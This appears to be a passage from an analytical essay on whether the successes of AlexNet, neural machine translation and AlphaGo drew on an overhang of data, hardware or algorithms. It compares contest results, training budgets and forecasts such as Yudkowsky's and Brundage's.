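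*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with eight layers, the first five of them convolutional. Its input was an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of parameters called a filter slides across the image and produces a strong output wherever the image matches a learned pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The first layer had 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, which moved four pixels at a time. Because each filter used the same parameters at every position, the layer needed only about 35,000 parameters to produce 290,400 outputs. Later layers detected patterns in the outputs of earlier ones.

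Every neuron in the last three layers received all the outputs of the previous layer. These layers contained most of the network's 60 million parameters. The final layer assigned a probability to each of the 1,000 categories.

Earlier networks usually passed each neuron's result through a curve that flattens out at both ends. Training measures how the output changes when a parameter changes, so it becomes very slow on the flat parts. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small network with these units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with the older curve. Vinod Nair and Hinton had introduced the idea for another kind of network in 2010.

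With 60 million parameters, the network could easily have memorised its training pictures. To prevent this, the team cut random patches from each image and flipped some of them, producing 2,048 slightly different versions of each picture. They also used dropout, a new technique that randomly switches off half the neurons in certain layers at each training step, so that no neuron can rely on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

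A GTX 580 had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the filters on each of two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) calls AlexNet a variant of the Swiss laboratory's design. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledged a resemblance but pointed out that the two halves of their network were connected.

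Training took five to six days, during which the network went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. If each card did the work of 10 to 60 CPUs, as the Swiss group's figures suggest, one training run on a single CPU would have taken roughly 100 days to two years. Krizhevsky spent a year trying out different versions of the network, which would not have been possible at that speed.

In the 2012 contest, a single AlexNet network had a top-5 error of 18.2 per cent. Averaging five networks reduced this to 16.4, and adding two more that had first trained on the full ImageNet collection gave the winning 15.3. The runner-up, which averaged several programs built on hand-designed features, had 26.2. About three points of AlexNet's eleven-point lead therefore came from combining networks. When AI Impacts later had five untrained people try the task, their median error was 19 per cent. AlexNet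 was the first contest entry to do better than that.

The organisers replaced 321 of the contest's 1,000 categories in 2011 and swapped 90 for dog breeds in 2012, so part of the change in the winning score could have come from the test itself. However, Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested AlexNet on the 2010 images, where its error rate was 17.0 per cent and the best published result was 25.7 per cent, so the changed categories do not account for the whole improvement.

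### Which parts mattered

Krizhevsky and colleagues removed some of the parts and measured the error again to find out what each contributed, a method called ablation. The table below gives the top-1 error, which is the share of images for which the network's first guess was wrong.

| Part of the system | Reduction in top-1 error, points | Reduction in top-5 error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | not given |
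| Two cards with twice as many filters, instead of one card | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging the answers for ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Scaling down a neuron's output when similar neurons respond strongly | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random changes of colour during training | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping the areas that the network summarises between layers | 0.4 | 0.3 |

None of these explains much of the result alone. The four reductions in top-5 error total 4.0 points, less than half of AlexNet's 8.7-point lead on the 2010 images, and such effects do not necessarily add up. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had no final scores for a version without rectified linear units, dropout or random patches, because it would have trained too slowly or overfitted. These techniques partly substituted for more hardware and more labels. Units that learn six times as quickly save about as much time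 as a graphics card six times as fast, and random patches provide more training examples from each labelled picture.

Better methods also appear to have helped without ImageNet. In January 2011 the Swiss group's record error on CIFAR-10 was 19.5 per cent. The AlexNet paper reports 11 per cent for a four-layer network on the same dataset. Error therefore fell by 44 per cent in under two years with no new labels, compared with AlexNet's cut of 34 per cent on the 2010 ImageNet pictures. Both CIFAR-10 results needed graphics cards, so the comparison does not show whether the methods would have worked on CPUs. But it suggests that the labels mattered less than AlexNet's fame implies.

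Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton gave more credit to the labelled data. In a prologue and epilogue to a 2017 reprint of their AlexNet paper, they wrote that deep networks had failed in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and computation, and they called Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient". They also recalled that most vision researchers expected that a good system would have to be carefully designed by hand. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This attitude helps explain why so few people had tried neural networks on a large scale, even after the Swiss results.

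### The hardware lottery

Neural networks are the main example of Hooker's "hardware lottery", in which methods succeed because they suit the available hardware. By Hooker's account, most of the necessary algorithms existed decades before 2012. Researchers had invented backpropagation by 1963, reinvented it twice, and combined it with convolutional networks by 1989. But CPUs were badly suited to multiplying matrices because of their limited memory bandwidth.

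Several groups built parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of these machines were better suited to logic programs, then the dominant approach to AI, and none sold well enough to fund new generations of chips. The programming languages LISP and Prolog also made it easy to write rules but awkward to write neural networks. In Hooker's view, it took a "hardware fluke", the reuse in the 2000s of graphics chips made for games, to rescue neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same with four graphics chips and two CPU cores.

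The experiments before 2012 support much of this. Steinkraus and colleagues chose neural networks over other methods because they fitted the chip. Cireşan's digit network would have taken half a year to train on a CPU, which also explains why few people had tried anything similar.

Still, hardware cannot be the whole explanation. Raina and colleagues trained a network of 100 million parameters on one card in 2009, three years before AlexNet, and by January 2011 the Swiss group had the same model of card that AlexNet later used. Hooker also argues that a single missing factor is enough to prevent a breakthrough. If so, unsuitable hardware could have held neural networks back in 1995, and something else could have done so in 2010. Google's cat experiment also shows that large networks could be trained without graphics chips, using CPUs at a much higher price.

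The word "lottery" also exaggerates the role of luck. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware design and prepare algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available. The people who struggled with pixel shaders in 2005 did something similar. They expected their program to speed up with each new generation of cards, and the cards did get faster. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that a hardware lottery can speed up progress as well as hold it back, because it concentrates effort on whatever works on existing machines, and gives AlexNet as an example.

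A deeper difficulty, which Hooker concedes, is that nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks, a 2017 alternative to convolutional networks, run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on graphics chips. They may be a good idea held back by the hardware, or just a worse idea than convolutional networks. The same doubt applies to any methods that graphics chips put at a disadvantage in 2012.

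### Judging AlexNet as an overhang

Both the data and the graphics chips were available before the method that used them successfully. ImageNet was three years old at the time of AlexNet's 2012 result, and researchers were using the GTX 580 for image recognition by January 2011. However, AlexNet also needed some recent inventions, notably dropout.

Graphics chips largely meet the condition that the stock grew for other reasons, although CUDA is a partial exception. ImageNet's labels do not meet it at all, and the dataset is better described as an investment in image recognition that produced results once a suitable method was available.

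Every contestant since 2010 had trained on the ImageNet labels, and none had reached an error rate below 25 per cent. Graphics chips were less fully used. A few laboratories ran neural networks on them, but the great majority were in gamers' computers, and most vision researchers were working on other methods. The combination of a large convolutional network, fast graphics cards and a million labels had gone unused.

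AlexNet's budget was ordinary. A student could train it at home on two consumer graphics cards, and other researchers could use the labels for free because Li's team had already paid for them. AlexNet is therefore unlikely to have won by outspending its rivals, though its budget does not include the years of work that went into the dataset.

Capability also rose quickly, and kept rising as rivals took up neural networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning error rates of 6.7 per cent in 2014, 3.57 in 2015 and 2.25 in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained person gets about 5 per cent wrong. Progress should slow once an overhang is used up, but AlexNet had not come close to exhausting the labelled data. Better networks and faster chips cut the error by more than half between 2012 and 2014, using the same training pictures.

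## Parallel texts and the switch to neural machine translation

Between 2014 and 2016, neural networks overtook the statistical programs that had dominated machine translation for years. Both methods learned from the same texts, which parliaments, international bodies and website owners had translated for their own purposes. These texts had accumulated, as an overhang requires, but they were already in use, since the statistical programs depended on them.

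### Parallel texts and how statistical programs used them

A parallel text consists of the same sentences in two languages, matched in pairs. Parliaments with more than one official language produce many such texts. Canada publishes its parliamentary debates, called Hansard, in English and French, and researchers at IBM trained early statistical translation programs on them around 1990. The European Parliament and the United Nations also translate their records so that members can read them. Researchers compiled the European Parliament's proceedings into a collection called Europarl.

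WMT, an annual translation contest that began in 2006, gives competitors standard training texts and a new test set, usually of news articles. For French and English, *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) lists 2.0 million sentence pairs from Europarl, 12.9 million from the United Nations and about 26 million more, nearly all from websites. Unlike the ImageNet images, which Li's team paid people to label, these pairs needed no paid labeling because the human translation already supplies the right answer.

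The leading statistical method was phrase-based translation. A program first works out which words correspond by counting how often they occur together in matching sentences. It then collects pairs of short phrases with the same meaning, such as "the house" and "la maison", and records how often each pair occurs. A separate language model, trained only on text in the target language, estimates how natural a sequence of words is. To translate a sentence, the program cuts it into phrases, tries many translations and orders, and chooses the combination with the best total score.

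The usual measure of translation quality, BLEU, compares a machine's translation with a human one. It calculates what share of the machine's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the human version. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, lowered if the translation is too short. An exact match scores 100, but a good translation can score far less, because most sentences have many correct translations. BLEU also underrates programs built on hand-written grammar rules, so WMT uses human judges for its official rankings.

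### An encoder, a decoder and attention

*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) replaced the phrase tables and the language model with a single neural network in two parts. The encoder processes the source sentence word by word and compresses it into a list of 8,000 numbers. The decoder generates the translation one word at a time, using that list and the words it has already generated. Both parts use long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 design that helps a network retain information over many steps.

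A fixed-length list of numbers may be too small to hold a long sentence. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) therefore added attention, which lets the decoder look back at every word of the source. For example, when the network translates "The man sleeps" into French as "L'homme dort", the decoder can look back at "sleeps" as it produces "dort".

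1. The encoder reads the sentence forwards and backwards. For each word it produces a list of 2,000 numbers that represents the word in its context.
2. Before the decoder writes the first French word, a small additional network gives each English word a relevance score. The scores might be 2.0 for "the", 1.5 for "man" and −0.5 for "sleeps".
3. The computer turns each score s into a weight by calculating e^s and dividing by the total for all three words. The weights are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05, which add up to 1.
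4. It multiplies each word's list by its weight and adds up the results. This produces a single list that mostly represents "the" and "man".
5. From this list and its own previous state, the decoder assigns a probability to each of 30,000 French words and chooses a likely one.

The English "the" can become "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun, so the decoder needs information about "man" before it can write "l'". Bahdanau and colleagues saw their network use "man" in this way when it translated "the man". The decoder then repeats steps 2 to 5 with new weights for "homme" and "dort", and stops when it produces an end-of-sentence marker.

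During training, the computer adjusts all the parameters, including those behind the relevance scores, to make the human translator's words more probable. The network learns from the same sentence pairs as a phrase-based program, and nobody has to label which words correspond.

### The contests from 2014 to 2016

On WMT's 2014 English–French test, five neural networks built by Sutskever and colleagues scored 34.8 BLEU when combined, compared with 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best contest entry. Training one of the networks took about ten days on eight GPUs. Bahdanau and colleagues trained a smaller network on one GPU for about ten and a half days. It scored 28.5 overall, but on sentences with no words outside its vocabulary it scored 36.2, slightly above the phrase-based system's 35.6. The phrase-based system had learned from an additional 418 million words of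 French text.

Neural systems first matched the best contest entries in certain language pairs. In 2015 the University of Montreal's network tied for first place in English to German, but it tied for sixth in German to English and came tenth of fourteen in Finnish to English. In another contest that year, for translating talks from English to German, a neural system beat the phrase-based systems by 5.3 BLEU points.

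A year later the University of Edinburgh entered neural systems for eight translation directions. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reports that they placed first or joint first in five. The lead was especially large in German to English, where Edinburgh's system scored 0.82 on the scale the organisers derived from the judges' comparisons, and the next seven entries scored between 0.25 and −0.12 (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*).

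New parallel text cannot explain that lead, because the organisers supplied only slightly more German–English sentence pairs in 2016 (4.56 million) than in 2015 (4.54 million).

However, Edinburgh's network also learned from text in one language, which phrase-based systems had long used in their language models. The team had an earlier system translate 4.2 million English news sentences into German, then trained the network to recover the original English from the translations. This technique, called back-translation, raised the German-to-English score from 28.5 to 36.2 BLEU. Averaging several versions of the network and re-ranking their translations raised it to 38.6. A good phrase-based system scored about 34.5 on the same test, so Edinburgh's network would probably have lost to it if it had learned only from the parallel text.

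The organisers had supplied 146 million English news sentences, far more than Edinburgh used. One GPU could back-translate about 200,000 sentences a day, so 4.2 million took the equivalent of three weeks on one GPU, and all 146 million would have taken two years. Using more sentences might not have helped much, since in Czech to English the first 2.5 million back-translated sentences added 4.1 BLEU points and the next 7.5 million added only 0.7.

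### Google's system of September 2016

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a much larger network, with eight LSTM layers in the encoder, eight in the decoder, and attention between them. Deep stacks of LSTM layers are hard to train, so the team included shortcuts that add each layer's input to its output. The system also splits rare words into common fragments, such as "feud" into "fe" and "ud". With 32,000 fragments it can handle almost any word, which removes the vocabulary problem that had limited the networks of 2014.

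Training on 36 million public English–French sentence pairs took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs. That is 576 GPU-days, seven times what one of Sutskever and colleagues' networks took and about 55 times what Bahdanau and colleagues' took. A single network scored 39.0 BLEU on the 2014 test, compared with 30.6 and 28.5 for the two earlier designs. The design had changed along with the hardware, so the extra computing power accounts for only part of the gain.

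Google trained its translation system on internal collections of parallel texts 100 to 1,000 times as large as the public ones. The finished system ran on Google's Tensor Processing Unit, which translated 3.4 times as fast as CPUs. Unlike graphics cards, which had accumulated because people bought them for gaming, these chips were designed for neural networks.

Google reported that the new system made 60 per cent fewer translation errors on average than its phrase-based service, but nobody had counted errors. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). They saw the old system's version, the new system's version and a human translation side by side. The percentage is the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed:

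(neural score − phrase-based score) ÷ (human score − phrase-based score)

Human translations averaged only 4.6 to 5.5, so the result looks different if a perfect 6 is the target.

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
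| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

On average, the new system closed about a third of the gap between the old system's score and a perfect score. Raters preferred it in every translation direction, so the advance was real, but the headline figure overstates it. The test sentences were also short and isolated, and Wu and colleagues left harder passages for later work.

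### How much text each method needs

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared how the amount of training data affects statistical and neural translation. They trained both kinds of system on 1/1024 of a collection of 385.7 million English words with their Spanish translations, then on 1/512, and so on up to the whole collection.

| English words in the parallel text | Phrase-based, BLEU | Neural, BLEU |
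|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

When trained on the smallest sample of parallel text, the neural system wrote fluent Spanish unrelated to the source. For example, it turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words of training data.

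The text doubles four times between 24.1 million words and the full collection. Each doubling added about 0.9 points to the phrase-based score and 1.35 to the neural one. At that rate, the phrase-based system would have needed more than seven times as much parallel text to match the neural system's final score. Koehn and Knowles closed most of the gap without more parallel text by giving the phrase-based system a language model trained on two billion words of Spanish. This raised its score to 30.4, 0.7 points behind the neural system.

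The type of text mattered as well as the amount. Networks trained on one kind of writing often failed badly on another, which was a problem because so much of the available text was official. A German-to-English network trained only on medical documents scored 3.9 on legal texts, while a phrase-based system with the same training scored 10.2. Another network, trained on translations of the Koran, translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls."

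The crossing point of 15 million words depends on how the neural network is designed and tuned. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that earlier comparisons had used settings suited to large collections. They tested this on German-to-English translations of talks. With only 100,000 words of parallel text, a phrase-based system scored 15.9 and a network with roughly the 2017 settings scored zero. After they improved the network's design, gave it a smaller vocabulary of word fragments and used much stronger dropout, it scored 16.6. With 3.2 million words, the same kind of tuning raised the network's score from 25.7 to 32.8, compared with 26.6 for the phrase-based system.

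Some of these improvements dated from 2016 or 2017, so the pioneers of 2014 could not have used them all. Even so, the result suggests that a large amount of text made neural translation easier to get working but was not essential for beating the older method. Neural translation's lead did, however, grow with the amount of text, from 0.7 points at 100,000 words to 6.2 at 3.2 million.

### An overhang of text already in use

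Parallel text meets two of the conditions for an overhang more clearly than ImageNet does. It existed before neural translation worked well, and people had translated most of it for reasons unrelated to machine translation. But researchers were already using it. They had trained statistical systems on Hansard for more than twenty years, and WMT competitors routinely trained on Europarl and United Nations records. Neural systems learned from the same text but improved more with each added sentence than statistical systems did.

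The parallel texts were already in use, and counting the unused information in them as an overhang stretches the idea too far. Any better learning method gets more from the same data, so every improvement in algorithms would then count as the release of an overhang.

Graphics chips fit the idea better, since phrase-based translation made little use of them. Sutskever and colleagues could process about 1,700 words a second on a single GPU, so training one network would have taken around a month. They called this too slow and used eight GPUs. Edinburgh's success in 2016 shows that a university could still afford enough GPUs to win, although Google used far more.

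The advance was also less sudden than it looked to outsiders. Neural systems improved over two years of public contests and overtook phrase-based ones in some languages before others. In Finnish-to-English translation, a phrase-based system still shared first place in 2016. Users of Google's service received those years' improvements all at once when the company switched methods, and other firms followed within months.

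## Game records, computing power and AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat one of the world's best Go players. It had learned partly from games people had played online. The next year DeepMind built a stronger version, AlphaGo Zero, without using any human games. Unlike image recognition and translation, Go therefore provides a direct test of whether the accumulated data was necessary.

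Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Amateur ranks rise through the kyu grades to 1 dan and then to about 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale that ends at 9 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called a handicap. Each extra stone makes up for about one amateur grade, so handicaps are a convenient measure of strength.

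### Monte Carlo tree search

Chess programs try out moves and replies several turns ahead and then score the resulting positions, largely by counting pieces. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) explains that this approach is difficult in Go because a player usually has hundreds of legal moves to consider, compared with perhaps fifty in chess, and because the number of stones is a poor guide to who is winning.

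With 200 possible moves, looking one move further ahead can take up to 200 times as much work. Processor power was doubling every two years, so programmers would have waited up to 15 years for processors fast enough to search one move deeper. Even then, the program might misjudge the position it reached. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

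In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the algorithm behind what programmers now call Monte Carlo tree search. Instead of scoring a position by rules, the program finishes the game many times with quick, partly random moves and counts the wins. Each of these trial games is a playout. The program stores the positions it has examined in a branching structure, the tree, and repeats four steps:

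1. Starting from the current position, it chooses a move that has done well so far or that it has rarely tried. It does the same at each later position until it leaves the stored tree.
2. It adds the new position to the tree.
3. It plays the game out from there to the end.
4. It adds the result to the record of every position along the path.

A common rule for step 1, called UCT, chooses the move with the highest value of

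w/n + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where w is the number of wins from that move, n the number of playouts through it, N the number of playouts through the position as a whole, and c a constant that controls how much the program explores. Suppose that after 100 playouts, move A has won 36 of 60, move B 15 of 30 and move C 4 of 10. With c set to 1, the values are 0.88, 0.89 and 1.08. The next playout goes to C, which has the worst record but the least evidence behind it. If C keeps losing, its value falls and the program returns to the other two. When time runs out, it typically plays the move with the most playouts.

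More computing power now helped, because extra playouts made the win rates more reliable and many processors could run playouts at once. After the program MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap in August 2008, one of its programmers said that doubling the computation let it win 63 per cent of games against the version without the increase. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn took each doubling to be worth half a stone, so a full stone would need four times the power.

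Other programmers quickly switched to UCT. David Fotland rebuilt the long-established program The Many Faces of Go around it in early 2008. He tested more than 400 variations in half a year and won that year's computer Olympiad (interview in Shotwell, 2010, *2010 Super Computer Go*).

This is the clearest example of an overhang so far. People had already bought the processors for other purposes, and the new method needed neither data nor an unusual budget. MoGo won its 2008 game on a supercomputer, but the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that in the same year Crazy Stone beat a 4-dan professional with an eight-stone handicap on an eight-core personal computer. The two results imply strengths only a third of a stone apart by computer-go.info's conversion between ranks and handicaps, although single games are weak evidence.

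The stock of computing power was also small. Six years of doubling every two years multiplies processor power by eight, which adds about one and a half stones at Hearn's rate. The long record has no dramatic jump either. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The program Zen improved slightly faster after the change. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* reports that it rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on the KGS Go Server, a website where people play one another.

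### Learning to predict moves

KGS also kept records of its games, which people had played for enjoyment and not to help AI research. But programmers were already using such records. By 2007, Crazy Stone had learned common patterns of stones from expert games, which helped it focus its search on plausible moves.

Researchers tested this kind of learning by showing a program a position from a game and having it predict the expert's next move. The scores below come from different collections of games, so small differences between them mean little.

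| System | Year | Expert moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 2008 | 34% |
| Best system with hand-designed features | 2013 | 41% |
| Clark and Storkey's network | 2014 | 44% |
| DeepMind's 12-layer network | 2014 | 55% |
| Facebook's darkforest | 2015 | 57% |
| AlphaGo's policy network | 2016 | 57% |

Maddison, Huang and colleagues described the 12-layer network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). Their co-author Ilya Sutskever had worked on the small network of 2008 and on AlexNet. The team trained the 12-layer network on 50 GPUs with 27 million positions from KGS games. Huang, a 6-dan amateur, predicted 52 per cent of the moves in a sample.

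The network could play without looking ahead, by choosing the move to which it assigned the highest probability. Playing this way, it won 97 per cent of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program. Against Pachi, a tree-search program, it won nearly half its games when Pachi was limited to 10,000 playouts per move, and 11 per cent when Pachi had 100,000.

Maddison and colleagues also trained smaller networks on KGS games. A three-layer network with 16 filters per layer predicted 37.5 per cent of moves and won 3 per cent of its games against GNU Go. With 128 filters per layer, those figures rose to 48 and 62 per cent. These gains came from bigger networks, which need more computing power, not from more records. Their ten-layer network was less than one percentage point more accurate on games it had trained on than on new ones, so it had enough examples. Clark and Storkey, working independently,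 said running time was their main limit.

A year later Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, did slightly better with four GPUs and about two weeks of training. They trained their network to predict the next three moves instead of one. It was only about two percentage points more accurate than Maddison and colleagues' network, but the strongest version won 73 per cent of games against Pachi with 100,000 playouts. Average accuracy is a poor guide to strength because a few critical moves can decide a game. The quality of the game records also mattered more than their number, since about 75,000 mostly professional games produced a better player than 145,000 amateur ones. With tree search, the program reached 5 dan on KGS, level with the best programs other than AlphaGo.

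### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo combined tree search with two kinds of neural network. DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict moves in about 30 million KGS positions, which took three weeks on 50 GPUs. Copies of this network then played one another for a day, and training made the winners' moves more likely and the losers' moves less likely.

The other kind, a value network, estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first tried to train it on KGS games, but the network memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so 160,000 games provide only 160,000 separate results to learn from. The network's error was 0.19 on the games it was trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. After training on these positions,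 the two errors were almost equal, at about 0.23. The KGS archive was large enough to train a network to predict moves but too small to train one to judge positions, so DeepMind used computing power to generate the missing data.

During a game, the policy network guides AlphaGo's search toward promising moves. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a playout. Without the value network, AlphaGo's Elo rating on the same hardware fell from 2,890 to 2,416. AlphaGo's policy network predicted moves no better than Facebook's, so the value network is a likely reason for AlphaGo's lead.

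In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in all five formal games, though it lost two of the five informal games, which allowed less time per move. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional from South Korea, by four games to one.

### Yudkowsky and Brundage on the jump

DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016 and said that people had thought such a result was at least a decade away. Yudkowsky wrote the same day that the win was at least ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go. He took it as evidence that progress does not always follow smooth curves. He also saw it as a sign that powerful AI might come soon, because Go masters rely on intuition that neural networks had now partly reproduced.

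Miles Brundage, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, replied the next month that any assessment of AlphaGo's success should first adjust for hardware, data and effort. Most Go programs came from one or two people or a university group, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people and far more computing power than any earlier Go project. Brundage argued that small teams and large companies follow separate trends, so part of the apparent jump from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo is a difference in resources.

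Yudkowsky's figure of ten years was based on what people had expected, and expectations differed widely. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had guessed ten years in 2014. A year before AlphaGo's win became public, the games researcher Michael Bowling told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Hearn's 2008 calculation gave 32 years if programs improved only through faster hardware, or perhaps 22 with better algorithms.

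The match results are a more direct test. Computer-go.info treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur, subtracts a third of a stone for each lower professional grade, and counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½ stones.

| Date | Result | Implied strength, amateur dan |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo beats an 8-dan professional with nine stones | 0.2 |
| March 2012 | Zen beats a 9-dan professional with four stones | 5.5 |
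| October 2015 | Zen loses 3–1 to a 6-dan amateur | about 5 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats a 2-dan professional 5–0 | over 6.7 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats a 9-dan professional 4–1 | over 9 |

From Zen's win in 2012 to AlphaGo's win over Lee, programs gained at least 3.5 stones in four years. That is no faster than Grace's long-run rate of one stone a year, so by this measure AlphaGo was not ahead of trend. But the losing match of 2015 suggests that Zen had gained nothing since 2012. Measured from that match, AlphaGo advanced at least four stones in five months and was about three and a half years ahead of trend.

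These are minimum figures, since beating a player doesn't show how much stronger the winner is. The gap is larger in DeepMind's own ratings, where the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 1,211 Elo points above Crazy Stone. If a stone is worth 185 points, as Hearn's assumption implies, the lead was about six and a half stones, or six and a half years of progress. Yudkowsky was therefore right that there had been a sudden jump, but ten years looks too high.

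Brundage's adjustment for hardware can also be tested, because DeepMind rated AlphaGo on machines of different sizes.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | fewer than 48 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines (Fan Hui match) | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
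| AlphaGo, many machines (largest) | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Brundage pointed out that with one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. With its 252-point lead, it would win about four games in five. But a second GPU added 557 points, more than all further hardware combined, and put AlphaGo 809 points above Crazy Stone on a single machine. That was two-thirds of its full lead, so the large cluster explains at most a third. The cluster did matter for the match against Fan Hui, whom DeepMind rated at 2,908, slightly above AlphaGo on a single machine.

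There is a stronger case for adjusting for training and effort. Training AlphaGo's networks took about four weeks on 50 GPUs, or roughly 1,450 GPU-days, compared with 56 for Tian and Zhu's network. One or two people built Tian and Zhu's program, which improved by two or three dan in a few months. A new version of Zen that reportedly used neural networks also briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Programs were therefore improving quickly without DeepMind's budget, which probably brought forward a result that others were approaching. Adjusting for data changes little, because Facebook's team used the same public KGS records.

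Brundage also cited a forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer who extrapolated the 2011 trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage counted this as one year off. Zen was 4 dan in 2011, so a program improving by one stone a year would reach 9 dan in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee.

But progress fell behind the trend between the forecast and AlphaGo. Programs should have been at about 8 dan in 2015, but Zen lost to a 6-dan amateur that year. Brundage acknowledged the slowdown and thought Yamashita would probably have revised the forecast if he had repeated it in early 2015. The forecast came out nearly right because a new method and a much richer developer made up for several slow years. Its near accuracy is a good argument against the claim that nobody could have expected AlphaGo so soon, but weak evidence that progress was steady.

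### AlphaGo Zero

Brundage wrote in 2016 that nobody would know how much AlphaGo depended on the KGS games until DeepMind trained it entirely through self-play. DeepMind announced a version trained this way, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. It started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random parameters.

The network has two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, the program runs 1,600 rounds of tree search guided by the network, using the estimate instead of random playouts. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. After the game, training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search in the next game. The search's choices replace the human experts' moves that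 were used to train the earlier networks.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses the win over Ke Jie to date superhuman play to 2017.

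DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. Human games gave the network an early advantage without raising the level it could eventually reach. They may even have held it back, since a network trained to imitate people also learns their mistakes.

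AlphaGo Zero's success does not prove that DeepMind could have done without the records in 2015. AlphaGo Zero used a better network design, and a program starting from random play needs an enormous number of games. It played 4.9 million in its three-day run, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At roughly 200 moves a game, that is about 4,500 days of play on one machine, so about 1,500 machines must have worked at once. If each had four of Google's Tensor Processing Units, like the machine AlphaGo Zero used in matches, the run needed about 6,000 of these chips. With the KGS records, Tian and Zhu had been able to train a strong move predictor on four GPUs.

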